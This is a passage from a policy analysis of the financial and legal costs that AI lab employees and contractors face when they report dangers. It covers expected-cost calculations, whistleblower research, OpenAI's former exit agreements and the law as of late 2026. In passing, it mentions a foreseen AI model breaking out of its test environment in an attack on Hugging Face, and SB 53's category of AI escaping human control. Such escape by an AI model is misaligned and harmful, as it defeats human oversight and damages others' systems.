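Successful dissent can also be invisible. If employees object to a plan and their managers quietly drop it, nobody resigns and no newspaper hears about it. Without the internal messages Lovely had in Brockman's case, outsiders would have seen only that Brockman had changed his mind about a donation. Coxon was more cynical, telling the Stanford audience that the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" to stop their employees from leaving in large numbers. If so, staff who stay because of such promises are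 giving up their leverage for very little.

A lab could make dissent easier to judge by letting an outside organisation survey its staff anonymously before and after each date on which they can sell shares. The survey would ask staff, and anyone who leaves, whether the lab should stop training more powerful models. If 20% say yes each time, but the number who say so in public triples once they have sold, then the money has changed what they are willing to say without changing their opinions.

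## Estimating whether an employee would report a danger

An employee who discovers a danger can resign, sign a letter, or blow the whistle by telling a regulator, the public or her company's internal reporting channel. An analyst cannot know what she would do, but can estimate what she would lose by reporting the danger and how much she would have to care about the harm to report it anyway.

She has reason to report if

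A + q × W > r × (U + C) + d × V

where

- A is the award she can expect for reporting
- W is what preventing the harm is worth to her, in dollars
- q is the chance that her report prevents it
- r is the chance that her employer retaliates by dismissing her
- U is her unvested equity
- C is the income she would lose over the rest of her career
- V is the value of the vested shares she still holds
- d is the fraction by which her report lowers the share price

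Suppose an engineer has $8 million in unvested equity and $12 million in vested shares. (Anthropic's staff options had vested in about the same proportions by the end of September 2026.) She sees a 30% chance of retaliation, which would also cost her $1 million in later income, and she expects her report to lower the share price by 5%. Her expected cost is

0.3 × ($8m + $1m) + 0.05 × $12m = $2.7m + $0.6m = $3.3m

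Her unvested equity accounts for $2.4 million of this, or nearly three-quarters.

An award with an expected value of $0.5 million would reduce the employee's net cost of reporting to $2.8 million. If she values her life at $10 million, Jones's figure, reporting would be in her self-interest only if it cut her own chance of death by at least 28 percentage points. She will therefore probably speak up only if she cares about other people.

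Suppose she thinks a new model will help someone start an epidemic that kills 1,000 people, and her report has a 1% chance of preventing it. Reporting would save ten lives on average and cost her $280,000 per life. Some engineers with $20 million in equity would pay that, but many would not.

The formula is crude. If the lab doesn't retaliate, her unvested shares also lose 5% of their value, which adds $280,000 to the expected cost. But unvested equity is partly payment for work she hasn't done yet, and a new employer might give her equity too.

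### A contractor with the same concern

A contractor who earns $60,000 a year and has no equity risks much less money. If there is a 50% chance that the company stops giving him work, and he would then need six months to find another job, his expected cost is $15,000, less than 0.5% of the engineer's.

Reporting still isn't easy for him. If he has $5,000 in savings, he could lose his home after six months without income. The engineer could lose her job, her unvested equity and $1 million in later income and still have $11.4 million in shares.

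The contractor also knows less than the engineer, who may have access to internal test results. Someone who grades a chatbot's answers sees a small sample of its behaviour and may not know which model he is grading. If the contractor's report has only a 0.1% chance of preventing the epidemic, it would save one life on average instead of ten. At $15,000, it would still cost much less per life than the engineer's report, but the contractor doesn't have the money.

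### What happens to people who report

The 30% chance of retaliation is an assumption, and research suggests it may be too low. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Employers retaliated in 57–67% of the cases, a range that allows for missing information.

In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of any money recovered. Only 21% of the employees who sued said they had escaped retaliation, and more than a third said the company had fired them.

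With a 60% chance of retaliation, the engineer's expected cost would rise to $6 million. But these studies miss reports that went well, because an employee whose manager thanks her and fixes the problem has no reason to sue and is unlikely to become famous. The risk may therefore be below 30% for a first conversation with a manager and above 30% for a report to the government.

The $1 million career loss looks reasonable. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with similar people at the same companies and found that the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower up to ten years later. For an engineer who earns $500,000 a year, an 8.6% loss is $860,000 over 20 years. However, the income data came from the neighbourhoods where people lived, so someone who took a large pay cut but didn't move would appear to have lost nothing.

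The share price is harder to predict. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Share prices fell an average of 20% in the two days around the revelation. A fall that large would raise the engineer's expected cost to $5.1 million. These were serious cases, though, and the study excluded any that settled for less than $3 million. A confidential report might not move the price unless the authorities acted on it.

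Employees revealed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator (7%). Employees come across evidence at work, while outsiders have to look for it. Of the 17 employees whose names became public, 14 said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties as a result of their speaking up. Ten others had hidden their identities.

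### Whether awards make up for the risk

Money seems to encourage reporting. American health care companies do a lot of business with the government, so employees who expose fraud there can often claim an award under the False Claims Act. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Two whistleblowers in their sample received $35 million each, and a third received $70 million.

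Health care may differ from other industries in other ways, but Dey and colleagues found a similar effect when court decisions increased the potential rewards in only some parts of the United States. Whistleblowers there filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The government also investigated each case for longer, and more cases ended in settlements, so the extra lawsuits do not seem to have been mostly frivolous.

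The average whistleblower in that study could expect an award of about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of the typical income loss of $6,500 a year. The same award would cover only 4% of the engineer's cost, so an award that is generous for most workers can be trivial to someone with millions of dollars in unvested shares.

Her assumed award of $0.5 million could represent a 2% chance of $25 million. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, so a $25 million award might be 20% of a $125 million penalty. Her odds could be much worse than 2%, since Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to only 47 people. If her chance were 47 in 24,980, the award would have to be about $266 million to have an expected value of $0.5 million. That comparison is rough because awards are usually for tips from earlier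 years, and an engineer with internal documents has a far better chance than most people who contact the SEC.

### Stock options and silence

Stock options can give employees a stake in their employer's fraud. If a company reports sales it never made, its share price rises, and so does the value of its employees' options. An accountant who exposes the fraud wipes out her own gains along with the executives'.

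*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tested whether stock options keep employees quiet. Companies that misreported their finances granted ordinary employees options equal to 2.49% of their shares during the misreporting, while similar companies granted 1.62%. Among the misreporting companies, those that avoided a whistleblower's allegation had granted 2.44%, and those that faced one had granted 1.37%.

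The pattern is consistent with the idea that stock options discourage employees from reporting fraud, but it doesn't prove it. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. For example, a fast-growing company might grant many options and also employ people who trust its managers too much to suspect fraud.

An AI lab's equity could have the same effect even if the lab grants it only to hire researchers whom its rivals also want.

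### When a danger breaks no law

Evidence from fraud cases probably overstates how willing AI employees would be to report a safety danger. People who help to hide a fraud can face prosecution, and fear of liability seems to have motivated about a third of the named employees studied by Dyck and colleagues. An engineer who says nothing about a dangerous but legal model usually has no such fear. If the lab has broken no law, it also pays no penalty that could fund an award, so her net cost of reporting is again the full $3.3 million.

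The engineer will also find it harder to be sure she is right. An auditor can compare a company's accounts with its bank statements, but experts can look at the same safety tests and disagree about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Her managers may honestly believe the risk is acceptable. If her report leads them to cancel the release, nobody will know whether she prevented a disaster.

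The attack on Hugging Face in July shows why the law might not protect an employee who reports a danger. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment and warned the government. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected her. Most American whistleblower laws protect private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and she would have been reporting something that hadn't happened yet.

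The size of the danger might make up for some of this. At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have had moral reasons for reporting, and only eight had financial ones. (Only four of them used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample is weak evidence of how well awards work.) Someone who would risk her career to report a false invoice might risk much more to prevent an epidemic.

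### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten departing employees with the loss of vested equity. Much of their pay came in units that gave them a share of the company's profits, which they could sell only in tender offers that OpenAI organised. Their onboarding documents said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the units.

The document that OpenAI gave departing employees included a promise not to sue, and it banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from telling anyone about the ban. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, so even those who signed had reason to stay on good terms with the company.

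Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in 2024. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk to keep his right to warn the public. After journalists reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take vested equity from people who refused to sign. Sam Altman, its CEO, said the company had never done so and he had not known about the clause allowing it.

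Even if Altman is right that OpenAI never carried out the threat, the threat may have silenced people. Former employees could not know how the company would treat them, and those who had signed could not warn anyone else. If the engineer's lab could take her vested shares whenever it retaliated, her expected cost would double to about $6.7 million. The threat would also continue after she left, when an employer normally has little power over what people say.

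In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Sayidali and colleagues report that the signers complained that their confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking up. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the dangers that worried them came from activities that were still legal. The signers asked AI companies to stop banning criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts.

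Whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, The Information reports. SEC rules prohibit using contracts to stop people from contacting the agency, and they apply to private companies as well as listed ones.

Kokotajlo's refusal helped remove a threat that every other former employee of OpenAI faced. The formula includes such a benefit only if the person deciding whether to speak expects it and cares about it.

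### The law in December 2026

An AI employee's legal protection depends on where she works, whom she tells and whether her employer has listed its shares.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for managing critical safety risks; other employees if they report a breach of the law | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Damages, court orders and legal fees |
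| EU whistleblower directive, with the AI Act | Employees, contractors and relatives who might suffer retaliation | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Compensation and a ban on retaliation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law and serious dangers to the public | The job back and double back pay |
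| US securities laws | Employees of listed companies; anyone can seek an SEC award | Fraud on shareholders and breaches of SEC rules | The job back, back pay and awards |

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* analyses the law, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, such as a misleading public statement about how the lab manages catastrophic risk. But if a catastrophic risk breaks no law, it protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" who report it. A court might decide that this includes most people who work on security, or only a few members of the safety team. An engineer may not know whether the law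 protects her until after she has lost her job.

The danger must also be of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping human control. The imagined OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face might not be protected, because damage to one company's systems would probably be less than $1 billion. New York law, by contrast, protects people who report a serious danger to even one person.

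SB 53 gives an employee more help if her case reaches court. According to the text published by FindLaw, she must first show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. That could matter a great deal in a dispute like the one over Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI, where she and the company give completely different accounts.

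A judge can also order the lab not to retaliate while the case continues, and must consider whether allowing retaliation would frighten other employees. If the order keeps the engineer in her job, her shares should continue to vest. That would be worth far more to her than the state's penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation. If the lab dismisses her, it keeps $8 million of unvested equity, 800 times the maximum penalty.

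Contractors get none of this protection. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, but legislators removed them from SB 53 in the final amendment. SB 53 also doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public, even in an emergency.

European law is broader. It covers contractors, and it can protect someone who goes public when danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. LawAI notes that it covers family members, which would be useful in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But it does not require governments to pay awards. The engineer in California could send evidence to European officials, but a European court would struggle to get her American job or shares back.

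Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill does not offer awards. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

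Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the original bill was still pending on 5 November. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate technology companies. That could help the bill, which already has supporters in both parties.

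Congress could also remove some existing protections. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state laws on frontier AI safety, including California's, with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill began as part of a longer draft with its own whistleblower section, which Sayidali and colleagues consider weaker than Grassley's bill. Whether the engineer gained or lost would depend on which protections remained after the negotiations.

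The securities laws already apply to Anthropic. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report fraud against shareholders. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's whistleblower award programme and lets people who lose their jobs for reporting to the SEC claim double back pay. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley's protections had led more employees to reveal fraud, but their data ended only two years after it passed.

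These laws can cover a safety danger if the lab has misled investors about it. For example, if a listed lab says it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, but the engineer knows it skipped the tests on its most profitable model, she could report the false statement to the SEC and might receive an award. She would have much less to report if the lab had warned in its prospectus that its models might cause a catastrophe and that its tests might miss the danger, because such a warning can protect a lab from the securities laws even though it doesn't make the models safer.

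### The labs' own policies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both updated their policies on handling whistleblowers' complaints. The Information describes OpenAI's revision as a response to concerns that AI start-ups were ignoring standard rules, and suggests that the change could put pressure on other labs. But OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative asked labs to publish their policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

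An internal report can cost the employee much less. If the chance of retaliation is only 10% and the share price doesn't move, the engineer's expected cost is $0.9 million instead of $3.3 million. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first told someone inside the organisation. At least 83% eventually went outside it, which suggests many were unhappy with the response they got.

SB 53 requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees who work on critical safety risks. The lab must update the person who made a report every month. At least every quarter, it must also tell its officers and directors about the reports, except those accused in them. LawAI warns that companies may still be able to work out who made a report. If only six people saw a worrying test result, managers could identify the engineer who reported it with little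 effort.

An internal channel is also less useful if the people who receive reports have already approved the model. The lab's lawyer has a duty to protect the lab's interests, which may differ from those of the engineer or the public. Directors with no equity would be better placed to judge the engineer's report, provided it reaches them before the model causes harm.

### Protecting unvested equity

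The engineer's expected cost falls from $3.3 million to $0.9 million if her lab cannot take her unvested equity in retaliation. No other change in this comparison helps her as much.

| Change | Expected cost | Cost after a $0.5 million expected award |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.3 million | $2.8 million |
| Her unvested equity is safe | $0.9 million | $0.4 million |
| The chance of retaliation halves to 15% | $1.95 million | $1.45 million |
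| The share price doesn't fall | $2.7 million | $2.2 million |
| She gets $2 million in double back pay if the lab dismisses her | $2.7 million | $2.2 million |
| The expected award doubles to $1 million | $3.3 million | $2.3 million |

In the epidemic example, protecting her unvested equity reduces the cost of each life she can expect to save from $280,000 to $40,000. The figure for double back pay assumes that she earns $500,000 a year, that she is out of work for two years, and that a court counts only her lost salary. Congress could make the federal bill much more valuable to people like her by stating that back pay includes equity that would have vested.

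A right to sue for the equity would help the employee less than keeping it automatically. If she had a 60% chance of winning, her expected cost would still be $1.86 million, and she might wait years for the money. A better rule would let her shares keep vesting in an account that neither she nor the lab could withdraw from until the case ended. A lab could write this into its employment contracts without waiting for Congress.

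Some employees would try to abuse such a rule, for example by reporting a danger just to keep their shares vesting when they expected to be dismissed for poor work. The rule should therefore require a reasonable belief in the danger and return the shares to the lab if the employee loses the case. Labs could still dismiss people for unrelated reasons, as they can under SB 53.

The rule would do little for the earliest employees, whose equity has mostly vested. For someone with $100 million in vested shares and $2 million unvested, the expected cost of reporting is $5.9 million, of which $5 million comes from the fall in the share price. Protecting her unvested equity would save her only $0.6 million. She would benefit much more from a confidential channel to a regulator that could fix the problem before investors heard about it, or from selling most of her shares before reporting.

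The chance that a report achieves anything matters as much as its cost. Raising that chance from 1% to 10% would cut the cost per life saved from $280,000 to $28,000, a larger improvement than protecting the engineer's unvested equity. Under SB 53 she can warn California's attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the lab has broken no law. Employees would have more reason to take the risk of reporting if a regulator had the expertise to assess their evidence and the power to delay a release.

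The contractor has no equity to lose, but he needs legal protection and enough money to pay his rent while he looks for other work. A lab could put $3 million, less than half the value of the engineer's unvested shares, into an independent fund that guaranteed six months' pay to 100 contractors who reported a danger and lost their jobs.
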